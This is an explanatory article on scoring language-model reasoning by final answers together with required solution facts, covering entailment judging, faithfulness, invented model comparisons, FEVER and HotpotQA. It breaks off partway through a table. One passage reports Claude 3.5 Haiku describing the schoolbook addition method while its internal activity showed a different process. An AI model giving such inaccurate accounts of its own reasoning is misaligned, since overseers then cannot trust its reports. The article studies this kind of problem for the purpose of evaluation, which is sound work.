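# Scoring AI reasoning by correct answers and by the facts a solution needs

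## Answers, reasoning and the facts a solution needs

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers compare these models by giving them problems with known answers in mathematics, logic, science or law. They usually report answer accuracy, which is the share of problems on which the model's final answer matches the answer key. A model can match the key without working anything out, so some researchers also mark the written reasoning. They list the facts a correct solution has to establish, check whether the model's text establishes each one, and give credit only when the answer is right and the text establishes every fact. This combined mark has no settled name, but "joint score" describes it well enough.

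Answer accuracy is still the standard measure of AI reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that developers' announcements and technical reports consistently present progress as the share of problems solved on the first attempt or the share of answers that exactly match the key, even for tests described as reasoning tests. These figures show how often a model was right, but not how it reached its answers.

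### Right answers by other routes

Guessing is the simplest other route to a correct answer. A blind guess on a question with four options is right one time in four. Guessing correctly is much harder on open questions. For example, answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Recall is harder to exclude. Nwadike and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and a person who had never met the term could not derive it from the question. A model can also recall the answer to a mathematics problem if the problem, or a near copy, was in its training text, which researchers call contamination.

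Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked for answers that a model could reach without any working. They had a small model answer competition problems with only a final answer, and collected its 64 most probable candidates for each. Across four benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), the correct answer was among the 64 for between 33% and 73% of problems. Sixty-four different blind guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one about 6% of the time, so chance explains little of this. The share was 83% for problems where the model's full written solution had jumped to the correct result without a valid derivation, and 63% where a solution with other kinds of flaw had reached the correct answer. They conclude that memorisation probably contributes, but don't claim it is the only cause. A model might also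 compute something useful without writing it down. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in school mathematics problems that models sometimes answer correctly before writing any reasoning. It proposes editing the question slightly so that its meaning changes. A model that memorised the problem should tend to repeat the old answer, while one that computes should adapt.

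A shortcut is a regularity that leads to the right answer without the reasoning the test's designers intended. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) lists some common kinds, including a keyword that often appears with a particular answer and a familiar template that the problem happens to fit. Nwadike and colleagues reproduce a question that asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, with "populated areas" as an option. A model can find the right answer just by associating the two phrases.

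Shortcuts show up when the regularity they depend on stops holding. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles and 50.7% on matched questions that had the form of a riddle but called for a literal answer. The more a model had memorised a riddle, the better it did on that riddle and the worse on the matched question. High accuracy on the genuine riddles therefore partly reflected memorisation.

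Solutions can also reach the right answer through ordinary bad working. Mang and colleagues sorted such solutions from their small model into six kinds. In one example, the solver simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and correctly gets 1/4. In another, it finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. The most common kind, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. An examiner would take a mark off for the unchecked division and give almost no marks for the crossed-out sixes, but both get full credit when only the answer is scored.

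### A puzzle and three traces

To score a model's reasoning, an evaluator reads the reasoning trace, which is the text the evaluator can see of what the model writes while working toward its answer. Developers of many leading models do not release the models' internal workings, so outsiders usually have only this text to evaluate.

The evaluator also needs a reference solution to compare the trace with. This is a worked solution that a person wrote or a program generated. A solution fact is an intermediate conclusion or piece of evidence that the reference solution lists as necessary.

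Take a small puzzle. Ana, Ben and Cy each own one of three pets: a fish, a cat and a dog. Ana is allergic to fur, and so keeps no furry animal. Ben's pet does not bark. Who owns the dog? The reference solution lists two solution facts: Ana owns the fish, and Ben owns the cat. The answer is Cy. Suppose that three models all answer "Cy", with these traces:

- The full derivation: "Cats and dogs have fur, so Ana owns the fish. Ben's pet does not bark, so it is not the dog. Ana has the fish, so Ben owns the cat. That leaves the dog for Cy."
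- The elimination: "Dogs have fur, so Ana does not own the dog. Dogs bark, so Ben does not own it either. Only Cy is left."
- The guess: "Cy sounds like a dog owner. I'll say Cy."

Answer accuracy treats the three alike. Most readers would separate the guess from the other two. The elimination is the difficult case because it is sound but doesn't establish who has the fish or the cat. The reference solution needs those two listed facts, but the puzzle can be solved without them. Nwadike and colleagues point out that most reasoning problems have many solution paths, so this difficulty isn't limited to toy examples.

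### When a trace entails a fact

A trace may contain a solution fact in different words or spread over two sentences, so string matching can miss it. The usual test is entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is.

Natural language inference is the task of judging such relations between ordinary sentences, and work on it uses three labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected some 570,000 labelled pairs of sentences. They showed workers a photograph's caption, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a caption that is definitely true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true (neutral), and "The pets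 are sitting on a couch" as one that is definitely false (contradiction). Workers could draw on what they knew about the world, so entailment here is looser than in formal logic.

The labels carry over to the puzzle. Take the solution fact "Ben owns the cat":

| What the trace has about Ben | Label for "Ben owns the cat" |
|---|---|
| Ben's pet is the one that purrs | Entailment |
| Ben does not own the dog | Neutral |
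| Ben owns the fish | Contradiction |

The middle row is the elimination trace. Its information about Ben is true and relevant but doesn't establish whether he has the cat or the fish.

The evaluator must use the trace alone as the first text, without adding the puzzle's clues. The clues already entail both solution facts, since otherwise nobody could solve the puzzle, so if they were added, even the guess would pass. Under strict logic, a trace that merely copied out the clues would still pass, so the evaluator must also decide how much of the inference a reader may supply.

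People do not always agree on the labels. Bowman and colleagues had about 57,000 of their pairs labelled by five people each. At least three of the five agreed on 98% of the pairs, and all five on 58%. Agreement was weakest for the neutral label. One pair combined a description of a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella and the statement that a happy woman in a *fairy* costume holds an umbrella. Three people labelled it neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The choice between entailment and neutral decides whether a trace gets credit for a fact.

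Automatic checkers may also take shortcuts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that in data collected this way the label could often be predicted from the second sentence alone, because workers had habits such as using negation to write false captions. A checker that had learned these patterns could judge a solution fact without using the trace.

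### Criteria for the steps themselves

Much of the work on scoring reasoning grades the steps the model wrote and uses no list of the facts a solution needs. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys this work and sorts its criteria into four categories.

Factuality means that the information in a step agrees with the question, a supplied document or reliable knowledge. If the document gives Einstein's birth year as 1879 and the step gives 1789, the step fails.

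A step is valid if it has no logical errors. Some researchers require the earlier steps to entail it, while others require only that it not contradict them. "Cy owns the dog" would pass only the weaker test, because it contradicts nothing in the guess. In mathematics, validity usually means correct calculation.

A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it uses. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no one has explained where the 42 came from. Lee and Hockenmaier call this criterion inherently subjective. They report that annotators of one dataset marked a trivial step ("A part of something is present in that something") as necessary, while annotators of another did not. Anyone who lists solution facts must also decide which are too obvious to include.

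Utility measures whether a step helps to reach the right answer. In a narrow version, the step must be part of a known correct solution. In a broader one, the evaluator has a model continue from that step many times and measures how often it reaches the right answer. A logically invalid step may still lead to the correct answer, and Lee and Hockenmaier warn that such steps can make evaluators overrate a model's reasoning.

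All four criteria start from what the model wrote, whereas an evaluator scoring by solution facts starts from the reference solution and looks for what the model left out. The elimination trace would score well on all four criteria, unless the evaluator used the narrow version of utility and compared the trace with the reference.

### Three properties behind the word "faithful"

Discussions of reasoning traces often use the word "faithful", which has more than one meaning. Three properties need separate names. Fact recall is the share of a problem's solution facts that the trace entails. Step validity is whether each step follows from the problem, the sources or earlier steps. Causal faithfulness is whether the trace reflects what led the model to its answer.

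Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, tie the word "faithful" to logical validity. They define a reasoning step as a set of selected statements and an inference from them. A trace is connected if every selected statement comes from the given context or an earlier inference, and it is valid if it is connected and every inference logically follows from its selection. This definition doesn't require the trace to reach any particular intermediate fact. They call a system faithful if its underlying computations mirror the definition, and they built theirs so that the component drawing inferences did not receive the question and could not work backward from a likely answer. Their use of "faithful" therefore covers both step validity and causal faithfulness.

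Later papers distinguish the two, but not all in the same way. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a language model rate traces for factuality, coherence, utility and "faithfulness". Here "faithfulness" takes the place of Lee and Hockenmaier's validity. In *ReFIne* (2025), a faithful trace accurately reflects how the model arrives at its answer. Nwadike and colleagues also reserve "faithful" for what the model relied on, and call sound steps "valid".

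In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful explanation to be complete, meaning that it discloses all the critical causes of the model's conclusion. Completeness in this sense differs from fact recall, because the considerations that led a model to its conclusion need not be the ones in the reference solution.

In the puzzle, each property can hold without the others. A model that has memorised the answer "Cy" might write: "Ana comes first and so does the fish, so Ana owns the fish. Ben and the cat both come second, so Ben owns the cat. Cy owns the dog." Both solution facts are present, but the steps are invalid and the model did not use them to reach its answer. If the same model writes the elimination instead, every step is valid, but neither solution fact appears and the text still omits that the model recalled the answer. A model that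 answers from habit might write, "The last person named is usually the answer, so Cy." That is a true account of how it chose, but the step is invalid and neither solution fact appears.

Real traces mix these properties less neatly. Barez and colleagues describe a triangle problem in which a model works out the longest side as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later uses 13 without acknowledging the error. An evaluator looking for the fact that the side is 13 would find it despite the plain error in the trace. They also report a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Analysis of its internal activity found two processes, one that calculated and one that resembled looking up an approximate sum for such numbers. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. Those steps are all valid and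 would appear in a teacher's reference solution, but they don't describe the processes the analysis found.

Reading that explanation more closely would not have exposed the mismatch. An evaluator with the problem and a reference solution can judge fact recall and step validity from the written reasoning, but has to look inside the model or interfere with it to judge causal faithfulness. One way to interfere, which Nwadike and colleagues recommend, is to alter a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes.

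## How the combined score is calculated

An evaluator combines the marks for the answer and the facts on each problem, then averages the results to get the joint score. The score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides a solution into facts and how much a reader is allowed to infer.

### From a list of facts to a score

The first step is to turn the reference solution into a list of facts. *What to Ask Next?* (2025) tests models on "turtle soup" puzzles, in which a player gets a short, odd story and has to work out the full explanation. A language model splits that explanation into core logic points and key details, which form the list.

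In *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), a program writes the puzzles, so the list of required facts exists before any model sees the problem. The solver reads invented letters, receipts and logbook notes to work out a set of facts, such as which name belongs to which crate. It then uses a rule in the documents to choose an action, such as registering or holding a consignment. Eisner counts a task as a success only if every fact and the action are right. This is effectively a joint score, except that the solver submits a table of values and a program checks it, so nobody has to interpret a free-text trace.

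The number of facts in a solution depends on how the solution is divided. "Ana owns the fish and Ben owns the cat" could count as one fact or two. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) allows a claim to be anything from a single statement to an entire proof, depending on the subject. In *FactEHR* (2024), several language models split clinical notes into facts, and the number of facts varied significantly between models.

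The evaluator next tests the trace against each listed fact, often using a language model as a judge of whether the trace entails the fact. The simplest verdict is yes or no, but You and colleagues use a probability. In their example, Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets, and a checker might put the probability that this entails "Sarah is going for an evening run" at 0.85. An evaluator who needs a yes or no has to choose a cut-off, and this fact would count with a cut-off of 0.8 but not 0.9. A fact gets zero whether the trace contradicts it or never mentions it.

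Suppose there are *N* problems. For problem *i*, let nᵢ be the number of listed facts and kᵢ the number that the trace entails. Let aᵢ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The measures are then:

| Measure | For problem *i* | For the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy (*A*) | aᵢ | average of aᵢ |
| Fact recall | rᵢ = kᵢ / nᵢ | average of rᵢ |
| All-facts score | sᵢ = 1 if kᵢ = nᵢ, otherwise 0 | average of sᵢ, the all-facts rate (*S*) |
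| Joint score (*J*) | aᵢ × sᵢ | average of aᵢ × sᵢ |
| Softer joint score | aᵢ × rᵢ | average of aᵢ × rᵢ |
| Retained share | none | *J* / *A* |

The retained share is the proportion of correct answers whose traces entail every listed fact. It is undefined for a model with no correct answers. The older benchmarks HotpotQA and FEVER use related formulas. HotpotQA scores answers to questions together with their supporting evidence, and FEVER does the same for verdicts on claims.

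The pet puzzle has two listed facts: Ana owns the fish, and Ben owns the cat. The full derivation gets 1 for the answer, for fact recall and for the all-facts score, so its joint score is also 1. The elimination and the guess each get 1 for the answer and 0 for everything else. If a model worked out only that Ana owns the fish and then guessed "Cy", it would have a fact recall of 0.5, a joint score of 0 and a softer joint score of 0.5.

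### Two models and a hundred problems

Suppose two models, X and Y, each attempt 100 problems with five listed facts apiece. These invented results sort the problems by answer and by trace:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all five facts | 40 | 56 |
| Correct answer, some facts missing | 40 | 14 |
| Wrong answer, all five facts | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, some facts missing | 2 | 28 |
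| Answer accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| All-facts rate | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Joint score | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Retained share | 0.50 | 0.80 |

X leads Y by ten points on answer accuracy, but Y leads by sixteen points on the joint score because only half of X's correct answers come with a complete set of facts, compared with four fifths of Y's.

The separate averages don't show that Y has the higher joint score. The two models have the same all-facts rate and X has the higher accuracy, so those two figures alone would put X ahead. Multiplying them also wrongly puts X ahead, with 0.46 to Y's 0.41. The product equals the joint score only if correct answers are equally common among complete and incomplete traces.

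Accuracy and the all-facts rate do set limits on the joint score. X has complete traces on 58 problems and wrong answers on 20. Even if all 20 wrong answers came with complete traces, the other 38 complete traces would have to accompany correct answers. At the other extreme, all 58 would. So X's joint score must lie between 0.38 and 0.58. In general,

max(0, *A* + *S* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*A*, *S*).

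The limits for Y are 0.28 and 0.58. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the evaluator has to record the answer and the facts together for each problem.

Models sometimes choose the right reason but the wrong answer, which is similar to giving a wrong answer with all the right facts. *Jev-ToM* (2026) asks models questions about what other people think or want, and has them choose both an answer and a reason from supplied options. A Llama model chose the right reason with the wrong answer 23.8% of the time, and the right answer with the wrong reason 13.0% of the time. Every model in the comparison chose the right reason with the wrong answer more often than the reverse. Choosing a reason from a list is easier than writing one, so these rates may not carry over to free-text traces.

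Evaluators also have to decide how to score attempts that produce nothing usable. *Jev-ToM* counts them as failures. Two of its models, Jev and Luna, got both parts right on 78.2% and 77.6% of attempts, but 7.5% of Jev's outputs were invalid or failed, compared with less than 0.1% of Luna's. Excluding those attempts would raise Jev's score to about 84.5% and barely change Luna's.

The choice of denominator matters even more for a retained share, which on its own can make a model that rarely answers look very capable. Eisner reports a figure called "earned decisions", which covers correct actions that came with a fully correct set of facts. Content filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of its 600 attempts, and only 14 attempts produced an answer. Its task success was 1.7%, but its earned decisions figure was 71.4%. Both figures are consistent with ten successes, divided by all 600 attempts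 for task success and by the 14 answered attempts for earned decisions.

### Partial credit

A model that establishes four of five facts gets the same joint score as one that establishes none. The softer joint score separates them by multiplying the answer mark by fact recall. It is never lower than the joint score or higher than answer accuracy.

The softer score can also change which model comes first. Suppose that when X or Y gives a correct answer with an incomplete trace, the trace contains four of the five facts. X's softer score is then (40 + 40 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.72, and Y's is (56 + 14 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.67, so X is ahead again. If the incomplete traces contain only two facts each, the scores are 0.56 and 0.62, and Y is ahead. The models tie when fact recall on the incomplete traces is about 0.62. Because the two scores can rank the models differently on the same outputs, an evaluator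 has to decide whether a nearly complete trace deserves nearly full credit.

Multiplying the answer and facts marks works better than averaging them. The guess in the pet puzzle scores 0 when the marks are multiplied, but an equally weighted average would give it 0.5 for the answer alone.

In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) multiply the two scores for much the same reason, so that a low score on either pulls down the combined score. They argue that a correct answer is more likely to come from chance or bias if the links between steps are weak, and that reasoning whose steps follow from one another has still failed to solve the problem if it doesn't lead to the right answer.

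The two parts of Sun and colleagues' score differ from answer accuracy and fact recall, and neither uses a list of reference facts. To test the links, they take the opening of a trace and have the model write a second continuation that contains a deliberate error. One example concerns a right triangle in which sin *D* = 0.7 and the side opposite *D* is 7. The original trace finds that the hypotenuse is 10 and the remaining side is √51. The corrupted version treats the remaining side as the hypotenuse and gets 10 for its length. The model then picks the continuation that follows better from the opening, and the score for the links is the share of comparisons in which it picks the original. For the other part, the model judges several times whether the trace is enough to reach the correct answer, and they average the probabilities of its positive verdicts. The product of the two parts helps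 to choose among candidate traces, but it would not replace an answer key because it depends on a model's judgment of the answer.

### Long lists make a stricter test

The all-facts score gets harder to earn as the list grows. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of establishing each fact, and success on one fact makes success on another neither more nor less likely. Its chance of establishing all *n* facts is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*:

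| Chance for each fact | 2 facts | 5 facts | 8 facts | 20 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The all-facts rate depends on how finely an evaluator splits a solution into facts. Suppose one evaluator divides a solution into five facts and another divides it into eight. A model that establishes 90% of the facts on either list would have an all-facts rate of 0.59 with the first evaluator and 0.43 with the second. Joint scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless their fact lists are similar in length and detail.

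The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. If fact recall rises from 0.80 to 0.95 on each fact over successive versions of a model, the all-facts rate for eight facts rises from 0.17 to 0.66.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this kind of calculation to question claims about "emergent abilities", which seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. A gradual improvement on each digit then produces a steep rise in the share of correct sums. They tested the idea by having models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Ability seemed to jump with model size when they scored whole answers as right or wrong, but it improved smoothly when they scored the same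 outputs by the number of wrong tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces). They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities previously claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, involved just two scoring methods. One gave credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only when the model gave the correct option its highest probability.

Others have objected that a smoother measure can give credit for the wrong thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which maintains that emergent abilities exist, makes a similar complaint about the Brier score, the squared error in a model's probabilities (lower is better). Two models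 that ignore the question completely can get different scores. Suppose each question has four options, each correct equally often. A model that always picks the same option with full confidence averages 1.5, because it scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the answer.

Fact recall has the same weakness. A trace can score 0.8 by containing the four easy facts out of five, even if it lacks the one idea that solves the problem. It is sensible to report fact recall beside the joint score. If the joint score jumps while fact recall rises steadily, the length of the fact list is a likely reason.

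These calculations should not be taken as forecasts, because facts are rarely independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their independence assumption is not true. When one fact leads to the next, a model that reaches the last has probably reached the others too. If a model establishes every fact on 80% of problems and none on the remaining 20%, its fact recall and all-facts rate are both 0.80, however long the list is. For eight facts with a rate of 0.95 each, the all-facts rate can range from 0.60, if the misses all fall on different problems, to 0.95, if they all fall on the same ones. Assuming independence gives 0.66, near the bottom of that range.

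In Eisner's results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar scores for fact recovery, 0.919 and 0.906 out of 1, but their task success rates were 39.8% and 80.3%. Technical failures left Astra with no answer on 50 of its 600 attempts, and those zeros explain most of its lost facts. Its average fact recovery on the attempts it completed works out to about 0.99. Opus 5.5 completed 591 attempts, so its errors must have been spread across far more puzzles, and a single wrong value was enough to fail a puzzle.

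Eisner concludes that most models can find the facts but struggle to turn them into the required action. The strict scoring could account for much of that gap. The puzzles have between 8 and 42 variables. A model with an independent 92% chance of getting each variable right would get all 8 right about half the time and all 42 right about 3% of the time, even if it always chose the right action. The figure for earned decisions also suggests that the actions were mostly right. If it is the share of correct actions that came with all the facts, Opus 5.5 chose the right action on about 88% of attempts. As a working hypothesis, Eisner also partly blames the scoring, which gives no credit to a model with 90% of the facts.

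One error can also make others more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the case where errors are independent and calculates how many steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no errors falls to a chosen level *s*. At a step accuracy of *p*, that number is ln(*s*) / ln(*p*). For an even chance, it is about 3 steps at a step accuracy of 0.80, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99.

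They then gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of the runs. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even after an error-free history, and it fell further as they added mistakes. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on the models they tested that reason at length before answering. For the others, step accuracy measured on short problems would overstate how well they do on long ones.

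### When the judge misses a fact

A judge's mistakes compound in the same way. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of the facts that a trace entails and never credits a missing fact. A complete trace with five facts passes only if the judge recognises all five, which happens 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time if its mistakes are independent.

Only about 43 of Y's 56 complete and correct solutions would pass, and about 31 of X's 40. Y's joint score would fall from 0.56 to 0.43 and its retained share from 0.80 to about 0.62. X's joint score would fall from 0.40 to 0.31 and its retained share from 0.50 to about 0.39. Y would still rank above X, but anyone who took 0.43 as accurate would think Y much less thorough than it is. With eight facts, only about 66% of complete traces would pass.

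An evaluator cannot correct the score just by dividing by 0.77, because the share of complete traces that pass depends on how the judge's misses are spread. As many as 95% could pass if the misses all fall on a few badly written traces, but only 75% would if no trace has more than one miss. The order of the models could also change if one model's style is harder for the judge to follow than another's.

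Judges can also be too lenient. If this judge wrongly credits a missing fact one time in ten, and each incomplete trace lacks exactly one fact, about 8% of the incomplete traces would pass. That would add roughly three problems to X's total and one to Y's, for joint scores of about 0.34 and 0.44. A trace that lacks several facts has almost no chance of passing, because the judge would have to make several mistakes on it.

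That protection disappears if the judge bases its verdicts on the final answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports judges whose verdicts depended mostly on whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning contained planted errors. If a judge approved every trace with a correct answer, the joint score would equal answer accuracy. X would then score 0.80 and Y 0.70, and both would have a retained share of 1.

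### What strict entailment lets through

Even a perfect judge would have problems if it applied the logical definition of entailment literally. The pet puzzle is small enough to show how.

Suppose a model writes: "Each person has one of the three pets. Ana keeps no furry animal. Ben's pet does not bark. The answer is Cy." This trace only restates the puzzle, but its fact recall is 1 because its statements, combined with the everyday knowledge that cats and dogs have fur and that dogs bark, imply that Ana owns the fish and Ben owns the cat. Restating any other problem whose solution follows from its wording also gives a fact recall of 1.

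Eisner controls for copying with a program that echoes the documents and must score exactly zero. It does score zero, but the scorer rejected all 600 of its outputs as invalid, so the result shows only that a solver must submit its values in the right form. Another control, which copies out the facts that the documents state directly, scores 0.737 for facts. A judge that reads free text doesn't require a particular form, so it couldn't reject copied text on that basis.

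The usual remedy is to give credit only if the trace states the fact or directly implies it. "Ana owns the fish" would count, but "Ana keeps no furry animal" would not, because the reader would still have to work out that she owns the fish. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on long research tasks, applies a strict form of this rule. A response earns credit for a checklist item only if it states the conclusion completely and attaches it to the right entity. Vague mentions and descriptions of searches earn no credit.

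Some cases are hard to score because a solution implies a fact without stating it. For example, it takes one small step to get from "Ana has the fish, and Ben's pet isn't the dog" to "Ben owns the cat". A rule that requires a complete statement would deny credit, and one that accepts direct implication would probably grant it. The strict rule penalises models that skip obvious steps, while the looser one depends more on the judge's sense of what is obvious. The judge in *DRT* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images and text, is fairly lenient. It counts a reference step as matched if the solution reproduces the main inference or result, even in other words or with steps merged or split.

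Contradictions cause a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) explains that in classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Suppose a trace contains both "Ana owns the dog" and "Ana does not own the dog". From the first statement, it follows that either Ana owns the dog or Ben owns the cat. The second statement rules out the first option, so Ben owns the cat. The same steps would prove any other claim. Paraconsistent logics block this inference, but an evaluator doesn't need to adopt one, because a judge can go by what the writer ends up claiming.

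Models often contradict themselves because they are correcting a mistake. Take this trace: "Ben's pet doesn't bark, so he has the fish. No, Ana can't keep a furry animal, so the fish is hers and Ben has the cat. Cy has the dog." Its final position contains both listed facts, and most teachers would accept it. The working rule is therefore to score the last position in the trace on each point.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses a stricter rule, instructing its judge to give no credit to an answer with any internal inconsistency. One of its examples is an answer that first gives eight as the number of basketball players who reached a certain score, then later concludes that it was seven or nine. This rule is reasonable for a short final answer, but in a long trace it would penalize a model for correcting itself.

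Scoring the final position also stops a model from getting credit for a fact that it found and then discarded. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models answered factual questions wrongly, they had often produced the correct answer early in their reasoning and then discarded it. A judge that searched the whole trace for the fact would still give the model credit.

The rule is not enough on its own when a trace contradicts itself without acknowledging it. In the triangle problem that Barez and colleagues describe, the model's final value of 13 is right, but nothing in the trace supports it. The method of You and colleagues works through a trace in order and keeps a claim as a premise for later steps only to the extent that the claims already kept entail it. An evaluator who applied this method before looking for solution facts could refuse credit for the unsupported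 13.

The submitted answer may also contradict the conclusion of the trace. *AutoRubric* (2025) has a judge check whether the two match. If the trace ends with "so Ben owns the dog" but the submitted answer is "Cy", the response would fail this check, even though "Cy" matches the answer key.

The elimination trace has the opposite problem, because its reasoning is sound but gets no credit. The judge in *DRT* separately counts valid steps that the reference solution does not require, including alternative reasoning and the elimination of other options. These steps still don't count as matches for the missing reference facts.

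It is better to list only facts that every correct solution needs. "Ana does not own the dog" and "Ben does not own the dog" qualify, because the elimination states both and the full derivation establishes both while reaching more specific conclusions. "Ana owns the fish" and "Ben owns the cat" don't qualify, because the elimination doesn't use them.

This requirement applies to intermediate conclusions, and a puzzle can fail it even if every clue is necessary. Eisner's program checks that each clue is necessary by removing it and confirming that a second solution becomes possible. The pet puzzle passes that test for the question about the dog. Without the clue about Ana's allergy, she might own the dog, and without the remark about barking, Ben might. Both clues are necessary, but neither of the original solution facts is.

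The answer "Cy" directly implies both facts on the revised list, because if Cy owns the only dog, Ana and Ben do not own one. The guess would therefore earn full marks for reasoning just by stating its answer. To prevent this, the evaluator has to remove the final answer, and any sentence that only states it, before the judge sees the trace. The full derivation and the elimination still support both facts after this step, but the guess supports neither.

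Some problems have solutions that share no useful facts. A geometry problem, for example, might be solved with either coordinates or similar triangles, with no intermediate result in common. A single list of required facts would then be either empty or unfair to one of the methods, so the evaluator would need a separate list for each.

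## Question answering scored on answers and supporting facts

Researchers were scoring answers together with evidence before language models wrote long reasoning traces. In 2018, two large datasets, FEVER and HotpotQA, paired each test item with the Wikipedia sentences that people had marked as settling it. A system had to return an answer and a list of sentences, and a program compared them with the human annotations. Systems at the time did not usually write out their reasoning, so the list was the main visible sign of how they had reached an answer.

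### Fact-checking with evidence

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) tests fact-checking with 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by taking facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. In a second stage, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified the verdict. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. Supporting it takes one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, that gives the county's population rank.

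The FEVER score gives credit for a claim only if the label is right and the returned sentences include a complete set of evidence. Finding only one of the two sentences about the riots earns no credit. If the annotators recorded several sufficient sets, any one is enough, and a claim whose correct label is "not enough information" needs no evidence. *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) explains that a system may return at most five sentences. Without that limit, a system could return whole pages and be nearly certain to include the right sentences. Irrelevant sentences among the five do not lower the score.

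The first baseline system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but its score fell to 31.87% when the scoring also counted evidence. A third of the test claims lack enough information to judge, so a system that gave every claim that label would score slightly higher, at 33.33%, with or without the evidence requirement.

Later systems did much better. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports on a competition with 23 teams. The winner labelled 68.21% of claims correctly and had a FEVER score of 64.21%. The evidence requirement changed the order of some other teams. One labelled 57.32% of claims correctly but had a FEVER score of only 22.89%, while Ohio State University's team labelled 50.12% correctly and had a FEVER score of 43.42%.

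The baseline probably lost some of its score because the annotators' evidence was incomplete. When Thorne and colleagues had experts search Wikipedia without a time limit, the regular annotators had recorded only 72.36% of the evidence the experts found. In 21.85% of 961 baseline failures, a manual check found evidence that the annotators had missed.

### Joint scores in HotpotQA

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions, most of which require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowd workers read the paragraphs and wrote each question, its answer and a list of the sentences needed to reach it. In the easier version, the system receives those two paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones. In the harder version, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

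Joint exact match is 1 if the answer and the set of sentences both match the record exactly, and 0 otherwise. It resembles the joint score described earlier, except that one extra sentence makes the score 0. Joint F1 gives partial credit based on precision (*P*), the share of what the system returned that is right, and recall (*R*), the share of the right material that it returned. F1 combines the two as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Precision and recall are calculated over words for answers and over sentences for evidence.

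Take a question about the band Mother Love Bone. It asks which band one member had belonged to earlier, and identifies him only as the member who died just before the release of the album *Apple*. The answer is "Malfunkshun", and the record lists five supporting sentences, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Suppose a system answers "band Malfunkshun" and returns sentences 1, 2 and 7:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
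|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
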